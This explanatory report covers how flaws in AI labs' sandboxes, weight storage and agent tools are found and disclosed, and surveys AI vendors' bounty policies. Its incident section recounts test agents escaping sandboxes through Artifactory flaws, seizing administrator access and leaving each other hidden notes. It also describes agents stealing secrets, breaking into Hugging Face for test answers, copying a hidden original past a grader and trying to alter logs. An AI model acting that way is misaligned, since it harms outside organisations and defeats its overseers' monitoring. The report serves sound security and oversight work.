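# How flaws in AI labs' sandboxes, weight security and agent tools should be found and disclosed

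## What is isolation infrastructure, and what does disclosing a flaw in it involve?

Isolation infrastructure means the systems that keep an AI model, its weights or its tools within set limits. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, rely on it whenever they train, test or store a model, or let it act on a customer's computer. Like other software, it contains mistakes. Some of these are vulnerabilities, which let a person or a model break a system's security rules.

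Anyone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell, and when. Telling nobody leaves the flaw open for the next person who comes across it, but telling everybody at once may alert attackers before a fix exists. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Such customs go back about 40 years, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that reviewed them in 2022. They developed around programs that one company makes and many people install, and AI labs only partly fit that description.

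### Sandboxes, weight security and agent tool environments

A sandbox is a computing environment in which code or an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) runs without free access to other systems. For example, a lab might give a model a programming exercise on a machine with no internet connection. The model still needs standard software packages, so the lab leaves one opening, an internal server that fetches packages from outside. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models reached the internet from a test sandbox of this design through a flaw in the server software that the software's maker did not know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, a term that also covers flaws the maker knows about but has not yet fixed.

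Weight security protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and, as the American research institute RAND pointed out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, gains the product of the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing power. A lab can make weights easier to defend by gathering them on a few secured servers, whereas research ideas spread through code, documents and conversation (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). For example, a storage system might let staff run a model but not download its weights. If a faulty permission check let any employee's account copy them, that would be a vulnerability in weight security.

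An agent tool environment is the software through which a model runs code, reads files, browses or calls other services. A coding assistant on a customer's laptop may be allowed to edit one project folder and required to ask before it touches anything else, and the environment enforces both rules. The environment also takes in text from strangers, such as web pages and emails, which can contain instructions that the model then follows. Security researchers call this prompt injection. MITRE (2024), which keeps the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry that draws on submissions about prompt injection. These systems overlap in practice, since a coding assistant often runs its commands inside a sandbox.

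### The life of a vulnerability

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped people disclose vulnerabilities since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the process into phases adapted from an international standard and assigns roles to the participants. The finder is the person, firm or AI system that discovers the vulnerability. The vendor makes the flawed software and can issue a fix. A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that helps when the vendor does not answer or when many vendors need to act together. The downstream user, whom CERT/CC calls the deployer, runs the software and has to install the fix. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and CERT/CC has held all of them at different times.

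After finding a flaw, a researcher reports it to the vendor. Many vendors publish a policy with a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw that outsiders may test. Some policies add safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports. A researcher who cannot reach the vendor can turn to a coordinator. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes how specialists at CERT/CC review reports of flaws in AI systems and, when a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected developers.

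The vendor then triages the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. This step has become harder. Participants at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program, which runs the public list of vulnerabilities, described a rise in duplicate reports, false positives and AI-written submissions that take long to read, according to the forum's notes (CVE Program, 2026). After triage, the vendor prepares and tests a fix, ideally with the finder's help. An embargo usually applies during this work, meaning that everyone who knows about the vulnerability keeps it from the public. An embargo cannot prevent rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw independently.

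When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice that names the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. A CVE, a public identifier for that one vulnerability, lets users and scanning tools track it. Some vendors skip both and make a silent fix, which gives users no particular reason to update quickly. Even with an advisory, users may not install the fix until much later. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* notes that providers of hosted services can often repair the software for most customers quickly, while software on customers' own machines stays unrepaired until somebody there acts. In the meantime, attackers can learn about the vulnerability from the advisory.

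What each party knows changes from one stage to the next. The table shows a typical case.

| Stage | Finder | Vendor | Coordinator, if there is one | Downstream user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The flaw, and perhaps not which products contain it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Report | What the report contains | That someone believes there is a flaw | The report, if the finder or vendor shares it | Nothing |
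| Triage | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whether the flaw is real, and how serious | The accounts of both sides, sometimes of several vendors | Usually nothing |
| Fix | Whether the repair works, if the vendor allows a check | The cause and the repair | Which vendors are ready to publish | Usually nothing, sometimes an early warning |
| Advisory | The public account and more | The public account and more | The public account and more | That the flaw exists, and what to install |
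| Installation | Little | Little, unless it runs the service itself | Little | Whether its own systems have the fix |

The downstream user learns of the flaw last and, for installed software, is the only one who can apply the fix. An AI lab is very often a downstream user.

### Who can fix it

Where a finder should send a report depends on who can fix the flaw. The following cases and the two labs in them, Alder and Birch, are invented.

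In one case, an Alder engineer sets up a test sandbox with sound software but leaves in place a network rule that lets the sandbox reach the company's internal files. This is a misconfiguration in Alder's own setup, and only Alder can correct it, so the report goes to Alder's security team, which may close the gap the same afternoon. The public will probably never hear of it. OpenAI's (2025) policy for its own systems, for example, assigns no CVEs to misconfigurations and generally none to flaws on the company's own servers. The reason is that customers have nothing to install. But another lab that has made the same mistake learns nothing from the repair.

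Now suppose that Alder configured everything correctly, but a flaw in the sandbox program itself lets code escape. A group of volunteers maintains the program, and Birch uses it too. Alder can switch the program off or put another barrier around it, but it cannot repair the copy that everyone else downloads, so the report has to go to the volunteers. Alder and Birch also need to know, because their sandboxes remain vulnerable in the meantime. A finder who tells only Alder may protect only Alder. Even after an advisory is published, users may struggle to work out whether they have the flaw. At the CVE Program's forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and missing identifiers make it difficult to connect a flawed component to the products that contain it.

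In the last case, Alder sells a coding assistant that customers install, and a flaw lets the assistant write to files outside the folder the customer chose. Alder is now the vendor, so the report goes to its public disclosure channel and Alder writes the fix. Customers have to install the fix themselves, so they need an advisory and a CVE. OpenAI has a similar policy and will generally assign CVEs for exploitable and important vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that require the user to act.

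A lab therefore needs a way to receive reports and a way to send them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that outsiders report to the company, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. An outside finder may see only that a model reached something it should not have, without being able to tell whether a bad setting or a bad component was to blame. The lab has to establish the cause during triage and, if a component is at fault, pass the report on.

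### How AI labs differ from ordinary software companies

Outside researchers can download a web browser and search it for flaws, but they cannot do the same with a lab's training cluster or the servers that hold its weights. Anthropic's policy for outside researchers covers internet-facing systems, and a well-built training sandbox does not face the internet. Even if the sandbox uses an open-source component that outsiders know well, they cannot check how the lab has configured it. Finding flaws in internal systems therefore falls mainly to the lab's own staff, contractors, and embedded assessors (outside evaluators with staff-like access).

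The first finder of a flaw may also be a model under test. Disclosure customs assume that a person notices a weakness and then decides what to do about it. A model working on a task may find a weakness and use it in the same run without telling anyone, and the lab learns of the flaw only if somebody notices unusual activity. CERT/CC treats evidence that attackers are using a vulnerability as a strong reason to speed up disclosure. It is unclear whether an escape during a test should count as such evidence, but it does show that the flaw is usable.

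Labs also deliberately use models to look for vulnerabilities, and the models find more than existing procedures anticipated. In response, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which AI labs may issue CVEs for flaws they discover in some other organisations' products. A person must validate each finding, and the lab must notify the supplier before it publishes. These conditions suit a planned search. A lab that discovers a flaw by accident during a test has the same duty to tell the supplier, but must also contain an incident of its own.

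Finally, several competing labs may use the same component. Shared components are also common in ordinary software, but there it is often easier to guess who uses them. Labs seldom publish what their internal systems run on, so someone who finds a flaw may not know which labs to warn. Anthropic asks researchers whose discovery affects several AI services to report it to each organisation separately, which they can do only if they know which organisations are affected.

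### Infrastructure flaws and behavioural flaws

Much of what people report to AI companies concerns the model's behaviour. The best-known example is the jailbreak. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets a model to do something its training should make it refuse. Other behavioural flaws include invented facts and flattery of the user. In all these cases the model produces text that its developer did not want, but no access control fails.

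Labs usually handle security vulnerabilities separately from jailbreaks and harmful content. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and directs them elsewhere. Anthropic's bounty program on HackerOne pays for vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, and the company gives a different address for reporting jailbreaks and harmful content. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, found a similar division across the wider industry. When policies addressed a given kind of flaw, breaches of ordinary security goals were in scope 91% of the time, jailbreaks 27% and invented facts 17%.

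The separation makes sense because in coordinated disclosure the finder has to stay silent for a while, which is justified only under certain conditions. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, states these conditions in the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* it adopted in August 2026. The policy reserves the treatment customary in computer security for flaws that people widely agree are undesirable, that could soon help malicious actors do concrete harm, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. Behavioural flaws often don't meet all three conditions.

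The main difficulty in treating jailbreaks like sandbox flaws is fixing them. A vendor can correct the line of code that let a program out of its sandbox, which shuts that route. A jailbreak is one of endlessly many possible wordings, and Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers can still defend against a particular technique. After Amazon researchers reportedly got Anthropic's model Fable 5 past its safeguards in 2026, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks their method in over 99% of cases. Such a filter is useful, but it does not let the developer issue the usual advisory, which tells users that a flaw is gone from a certain version onwards.

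It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw. The Fable 5 report led the US government to impose export controls, yet Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could do the same work, and the company regarded the case as borderline. Some flaws have no clear owner. CERT/CC once handled a weakness shared by every image or text classifier trained by a standard method, and could not say which vendor should receive the report. Keeping a flaw secret may also do harm if no fix is coming. For each behavioural flaw, Transluce therefore considers whether the developer is likely to fix it during the waiting period, and whether publication would help consumers choose a safer product without much helping attackers.

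Some researchers would prefer a single, wider category. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes the reporting of harms from AI as ad hoc and uses computer security practices as a model for something broader. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" for anything that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, or other undesirable effects, and treats vulnerabilities as one kind of flaw. This makes sense for a public reporting form, because people should not have to classify a problem before reporting it. That does not mean every report submitted through the form should be under the same embargo.

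Some cases are borderline under any scheme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets forbidden answers from a model whatever the question. Transluce treats these jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities because of the damage they could do, even though they may be impossible to fix completely. Prompt injection is harder to classify, and Piao and colleagues found it in scope 71% of the time. They also describe the view that the mechanism hardly matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

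There are good reasons to take that view of agent tool environments. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that a working group on AI told the board that most problems arise in the applications built around models. The chip maker NVIDIA likewise argues that CVEs generally belong to the frameworks and applications that load a model. If a hostile web page causes a coding assistant to write an insulting comment, the model has misbehaved, but if the page causes it to read a password file that the environment should have kept out of its reach, the environment has a vulnerability. The environment's vendor can fix that vulnerability even if the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

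## How did the flaws made public in 2026 come to light?

Much of what outsiders know about failures of isolation infrastructure comes from a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test sandbox. JFrog, which makes the software they escaped through, announced a fix on 27 July. OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported that its models had broken into three other organisations. The companies have published enough dates to show how long most of the flaws stayed open, although their accounts differ in places.

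### From the first signs to OpenAI's statement

OpenAI ran Artifactory as the internal package server for its sandboxes. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI dated the first known misuse to 20 April, when an agent wrote a stray file to the server. In May, agents began leaving one another notes there, and on 26 May some of them used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the incident in July did not know about the message board or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

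On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, used a different flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and the agents kept their administrator access for another week.

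The episode ended because the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt copy running early on 6 July. OpenAI reported the administrator flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

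Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The rebuild had wiped the message board and closed the known route to administrator access, but Artifactory had other flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious security signals from routine ones, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws used to get in and had told law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack records, more than 17,000 events, with commercial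 AI models, but lost time because the providers' safety filters blocked the material. They then switched to an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a research computing cluster. They also got partway through exploiting a Linux flaw that already had a public CVE, so OpenAI had to worry about known flaws as well as unknown ones.

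The two investigations came together on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

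OpenAI's first statement left out many details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing the company for more and that it had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI described the events at a security conference on 5 August and published the report three weeks later, 36 days after its first statement.

### How long each flaw stayed open

The incident involved several vulnerabilities with separate histories, which the table groups by what they allowed. Of the flaws listed, OpenAI names a CVE only for the one that let agents replace a trusted test file. The CVEs for administrator access and for running code on the Artifactory server come from matching OpenAI's descriptions with JFrog's advisories.

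| What the flaw allowed | First known use | First use to detection | Detection to report | Report to public fix | Release with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access from a sandbox, before the rebuild | 26 May | Staff saw it at about the same time | No date published | Unknown | No CVE identified |
| Administrator access to Artifactory (CVE-2026-65616) | 26 June | 9 days | 1 day | 21 days to the advisory; the fix may have come earlier | 7.146.27 |
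| Internet access from a sandbox, after the rebuild | 8 July | 11 to 12 days | Probably 2 days or less | About 6 days, if the July release covered it | No CVE identified |
| Replacing a trusted test file with an agent's own (CVE-2026-66384) | 9 July | At least 10 days | No date published | Advisory on 12 August, 34 days after first use | 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 |
| Running code on the Artifactory server (CVE-2026-65617) | 13 July | 6 to 7 days | No date published | Advisory on 27 July, 14 days after first use | 7.146.34 and 7.161.15, and patches for older versions |
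| Running code on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 2 to 5 days | None needed | Closed by 16 July | None; Hugging Face repaired its own service |

OpenAI took nine days to find the compromise involving the administrator flaw and one day to report it. Its first alert had come a day after the flaw was first used. If the on-call staff had stopped the run and examined the server on 27 June, JFrog could have received the report more than a week sooner.

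JFrog may have released the fix for the administrator flaw before it publicly warned customers about it. It published 13 Artifactory advisories on 27 July. Nine of them list 7.161.15, the release that JFrog told self-hosted customers to install. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in that release's notes. The other four advisories, including the one for the administrator flaw, concern flaws that JFrog had repaired in lower-numbered releases. The administrator flaw was fixed in 7.146.27, seven patch numbers before 7.146.34, which fixed the code-execution flaw. The advisory gives no release date for 7.146.27, but customers who updated promptly may have had the repair before 27 July without knowing why they needed it. The 21 days therefore measure the wait for a public warning.

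Two more of the 13 flaws had fixes in an older line of releases, in versions 7.133.6 and 7.133.11. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.133.3 Self-Managed* (2026) dates an earlier version in that line, 7.133.3, to 22 January. The fixes may have been months old when JFrog announced the flaws, but that depends on when the two later versions came out.

JFrog published 25 more advisories on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August, bringing the total to 43 in about five weeks. Its page lists nine for the preceding two and a half years. Not all of the 43 came from the incident, but the jump suggests that Artifactory had contained many findable flaws for some time. One record from the 12 August batch, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026), credits an OpenAI employee with finding a minor flaw and shows that JFrog reserved the identifier on 23 July. If JFrog did so in response to a report, customers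 waited 20 days to hear about the flaw.

Anyone reconstructing a later incident will have less information. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, customers must now log in to get self-hosted releases and the full release notes. On 26 October the company announced fixes for several high-severity flaws but withheld the CVEs to protect customers who had not yet upgraded.

### Where JFrog's account and OpenAI's dates differ

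JFrog wrote in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (27 July 2026) that OpenAI had disclosed the vulnerabilities "responsibly and immediately" and that JFrog had acted just as urgently. In an update on 5 August, JFrog added that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event".

For the administrator flaw, "immediately" is fair counting from 5 July, when responders understood what had happened, but the report came ten days after the flaw was first used. OpenAI has not published when it reported the later flaws. It wrote in a statement on 21 July that it had told the vendor about the zero-day that gave the models internet access, so it probably reported that flaw within two days of the alert on 19 July.

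The claim about a fully patched system is harder to fit to any date. JFrog did not say what the first security event was. If it was the discovery on 5 July, the rebuilt server was running within two days, but agents soon exploited other flaws in it. OpenAI's account of the rebuild describes blocking routes and withdrawing credentials, which a customer can do without a patch. If the event was the alert on 19 July, OpenAI was still working with JFrog on a patch two days later, and was removing Artifactory from the affected research environment. JFrog may have meant only that the administrator flaw was patched, but then "fully patched" is an overstatement.

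The timing of disclosure also mattered to everyone else who ran Artifactory. JFrog wrote in the same post that a vendor who sits on a zero-day "for weeks" helps attackers. Three weeks passed between OpenAI's report of 6 July and the public advisory. That is well within the deadlines that finders commonly set, and a vendor needs some of that time to build and test a fix. But models had already used this flaw in a real takeover, which is a reason to move faster. Whether JFrog was slow depends on when it released 7.146.27 and when it first warned self-hosted customers to upgrade, and it has given neither date.

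It is also unclear what OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July. The technical report refers to a single vulnerability, the one that gave agents administrator access. But agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory by other means since 26 May, and OpenAI's responders restricted that kind of request during the rebuild. If the July report to JFrog left this out, JFrog lost two weeks it could have spent working on the problem that mattered most for containment. OpenAI has attributed the internet access of 8 July to a separate, previously unknown flaw, but has not explained how closely it resembled the earlier one.

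### Anthropic's review of old test sessions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's statement two days earlier. Anthropic had received no alert or complaint. It searched for sessions in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, found suspicious transcripts the same day, and halted all its cyber evaluations. By Friday 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified the three affected organisations and its testing partner on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

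The review covered 141,006 test sessions, six of which involved a break-in. Four of those six hit the same company. In that case the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, code that a model had put online ran on 15 outside systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The earliest incidents in the review dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

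The cause was a misconfigured test environment provided by Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run security tests for Anthropic. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. There was no vendor to notify and no patch for anyone else to install. Anthropic listed checks that it or Irregular could have made, such as testing every path to the internet before the exercise began and watching the logs while it ran. The two firms carried out the review together, and Irregular also opened its own investigation.

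By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The public registry where the model had placed its code removed it automatically after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic. The best evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts. In all four sessions against the first company, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Nobody acted on those transcripts until July.

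A wider search later found an incident that the first had missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages and picked out 9.2 million for closer examination. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened at least six months earlier, in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems during a test that, like the earlier ones, came from the same partner.

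### Who noticed first

Except for the Linux flaw, which was already public, a model used each of these weaknesses before any person is known to have found it. Outside researchers had studied Artifactory for years, and JFrog's older advisories credit people at Apple and GitHub with finding flaws, but OpenAI's agents still found several that they had missed. People contributed to the discovery by noticing what the agents were doing, and the first sign came from a different place each time.

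At OpenAI the earliest signs came from staff in May and from network monitoring in June, but neither led to a halt. The company's problem was therefore judgement and communication as much as detection. OpenAI is now writing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test. It is also building a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond. These changes will probably matter more than additional monitoring, because the responders on 27 June had already connected the activity to the right test.

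The outage was luck, and AI labs can't rely on intruders being clumsy enough to cause one. The agents had created a lasting administrator account, and there is no obvious reason they would have lost it if they had put less load on the server.

Victims are also an unreliable source. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but it is a technology company with its own security team and AI-assisted monitoring. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Even Hugging Face could not tell on its own who was behind the attack, although its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server.

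Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed old logs and found problems that everyone had missed. Once it decided to look, Anthropic needed only two days to identify incidents that had been in its records since the spring. After its own incident, OpenAI went back through millions of past training and test runs and found further weaknesses in its isolation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. A flaw in the setup let it reach the hidden original and copy it, and the automatic grader rewarded the result. Another agent gave itself full control of its machine to change the date on a post. Neither case had harmed an outsider, so no victim would have reported it.

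The method works only if the lab keeps accurate transcripts. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to fool the automatic graders, though none of the attempts the company observed changed the records that its monitors use. Reviewers must also know roughly what they are looking for, and both labs had a recent example to guide their search. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed, which checks models' written reasoning as they work, would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI had just spent weeks studying that incident, and a new kind of escape might be harder to recognise.

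The main problem with log review is that it comes late. Credentials had been stolen from outside companies months before Anthropic read the transcripts. Reviewing sessions within hours of the test would remove most of that delay, and Anthropic has said it will expand its continuous monitoring. OpenAI plans regular automated attacks on its own research systems, which could find a flaw before a model under test does.

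We cannot tell from these cases how often isolation fails, because we can count only the failures that were made public. Hugging Face published first, its evidence helped OpenAI recognise its own part, and OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic's search. A lab that has never searched its transcripts has no findings to disclose, and one that found and corrected a bad setting may have seen no reason to tell anyone. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and researchers who allege that OpenAI has not disclosed at least ten sites its agents used.

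## What may outside researchers test, and what protects them?

Outside researchers could have searched their own copies of Artifactory for the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in the summer of 2026. But they would have needed OpenAI's permission to test its copy, because entering someone else's computer without permission is generally a crime, even if the intruder means well. Companies give that permission through disclosure policies and bug bounty terms, and the wording affects which systems outsiders examine and how much legal risk they take.

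### What 264 AI vendors allow

A University of Edinburgh study by Piao and colleagues, which appeared at USENIX Security 2026, shows how unevenly AI companies permit outside researchers to test their products. The researchers took lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner and grouped the entries into 264 companies. They looked for each company's vulnerability disclosure policy in standard security contact files, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches, and collected 168 documents.

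Only 48 of these mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The team also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to the AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025.

Ninety-six of the 264 companies (36%) had no channel for reporting security problems, while 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. The share without a channel was lowest among companies that build models (8%) and highest among providers of data science and machine learning platforms (68%). Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That gives an AI lab little protection, because the lab may run such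 software inside its own network, where its models can reach it.

The policies that mention AI contain 140 statements about whether a particular kind of flaw is in scope. The table gives the counts for the kinds most relevant here, with two behavioural flaws for comparison.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
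| Damage to system integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The usual reasons for refusing a report were that the model was behaving as expected, that the flaw had no demonstrable impact, or that nobody could reproduce it reliably. (The count for invented facts works out at 14%, slightly below the 17% in the paper's introduction.)

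These numbers are small. Supply chain flaws come up only five times, so the great majority of vendors give researchers no guidance about them. "Model extraction" usually means reconstructing a model from its answers to many questions, not copying the weights off a server. The figure for it shows that vendors worry about losing their models, but not that they invite outsiders to test the systems that store them.

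Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups by their attitude to AI flaws. They call 46 vendors proactive because they explain in some form how to report such flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, actively encourage reports and give guidance on testing. Another 115 vendors are silent, meaning that they accept security reports but have not adapted their policies to AI. Silent vendors do not always refuse reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had repaired one that let a prompt injection run code. The other 103 vendors are restrictive. Seven of them refuse AI reports outright, and the other 96 have no reporting channel.

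The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents and with academic security papers. Vendors were often late to cover new attacks. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly brought such attacks into scope until Google and Microsoft in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Policies and papers concentrate on technical attacks, but discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents.

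This does not show that technical flaws matter less. The incident database relies heavily on press reports, so it misses flaws that companies repair quietly. Its incidents stop at the end of 2024, and none resembles the sandbox escapes of 2026. The study also had no access to private bounty programs or companies' internal testing.

### The rules at the largest labs

The published rules mostly suit tests of products, such as a coding assistant that researchers run on their own machines or a chatbot that executes code. The next table compares four companies' rules. It uses Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 and Google's and Microsoft's rules as they stood in 2025. For OpenAI, it combines the security bounty opened in April 2023 with the safety bounty added in March 2026.

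| Company | Sandbox escape | Access to weights | Agent tools | Suppliers' systems | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not named, though flaws in infrastructure and code count | Not named | In scope, with exceptions | No express permission | After written confirmation |
| OpenAI | Counts if code runs outside the product's sandbox | Not named, though leaks of proprietary information count | In scope | Only within the supplier's own terms | After permission, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days |
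| Google | In scope as a way of running code on its servers | Theft of a complete model is in scope | In scope if an attacker can trigger harmful actions | Out of scope | After reasonable notice |
| Microsoft | In scope if it critically affects an online service | Model extraction is in scope | In scope for Copilot products | Flaws in suppliers' code count if they critically affect Microsoft's services | After the fix |

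Meta also runs a public bounty and asks researchers to give it reasonable time to fix flaws before they publish. Piao and colleagues found that Meta's policy gave considerable attention to model theft.

OpenAI (2026) designed its safety bounty for harms that might not count as ordinary vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of hostile text that takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Reports of access beyond a user's permissions go to the security bounty. OpenAI now offers a bounty for these agent flaws, although Piao and colleagues had listed it among the vendors that took AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel.

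Anthropic accepts reports about its coding assistant, Claude Code, but makes exceptions that matter for containment. In one mode, Claude Code may edit any file in the working folder without asking. If other software then executes an edited file, Anthropic treats the result as the user's responsibility. Anthropic was also redesigning the prompt that asks users to approve commands, and warned that it would probably close new reports of ways around the prompt as duplicates. Both positions are defensible, since the user chose the mode and the redesign may fix many flaws at once. However, researchers who want to be paid have less reason to test the prompt until the redesign is finished.

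None of the four companies clearly invites outsiders to test the sandboxes in which it trains and evaluates models. An outsider who found a way into one of these sandboxes could report it, and it would probably qualify as an infrastructure flaw. Searching for a way in is harder to justify under rules that allow researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists.

### Who decides when a finder may publish

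Anthropic's bounty rules support a researcher's right to publish but forbid disclosing a flaw, or even its existence, to any third party before the company confirms in writing. They set no deadline for Anthropic to answer. A researcher whose report stalls must keep waiting or break the rules and risk losing the safe harbour. By contrast, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives other vendors 30 days to deal with high-severity and critical flaws that Anthropic reports to them.

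The rule also causes trouble when the flaw is in a supplier's product. The supplier is a third party, so the rule, read literally, would stop the researcher from warning the only company able to write the fix. Anthropic separately promises never to restrict reports of "similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services", which probably covers warning the supplier. Saying so explicitly would be safer, because a researcher who is unsure may tell only Anthropic.

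Anthropic is stricter about jailbreaks. Its separate jailbreak program requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to get Anthropic's express consent before publishing a jailbreak, even one the company has already dealt with. There is a case for secrecy here, because participants look for ways to extract detailed information about biological threats. The same terms would be hard to defend for a sandbox flaw, because other users need to know what to install.

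OpenAI requires people who report a security incident to share the information unconditionally. This bars them from demanding money for the details, but it may also bar them from insisting that the company agree to a publication date before they report.

### What safe harbour can and cannot promise

Safe harbour is less common than the large labs' policies might suggest. Piao and colleagues found it in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. In total, roughly 54 companies offer it, about one in five of the sample.

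Besides promising not to sue, a company can declare the research authorised. This protects researchers more, because computer-crime laws generally depend on whether the person had permission. The bounty platform HackerOne offers its clients standard wording for such a declaration. Anthropic promises that it "will not pursue any legal action" over good-faith research, and its invitation to test presumably implies permission. But Anthropic itself decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. It says it will generally presume good faith if the person followed its guidelines, which include not keeping data, not using other people's accounts and reporting any accidental access.

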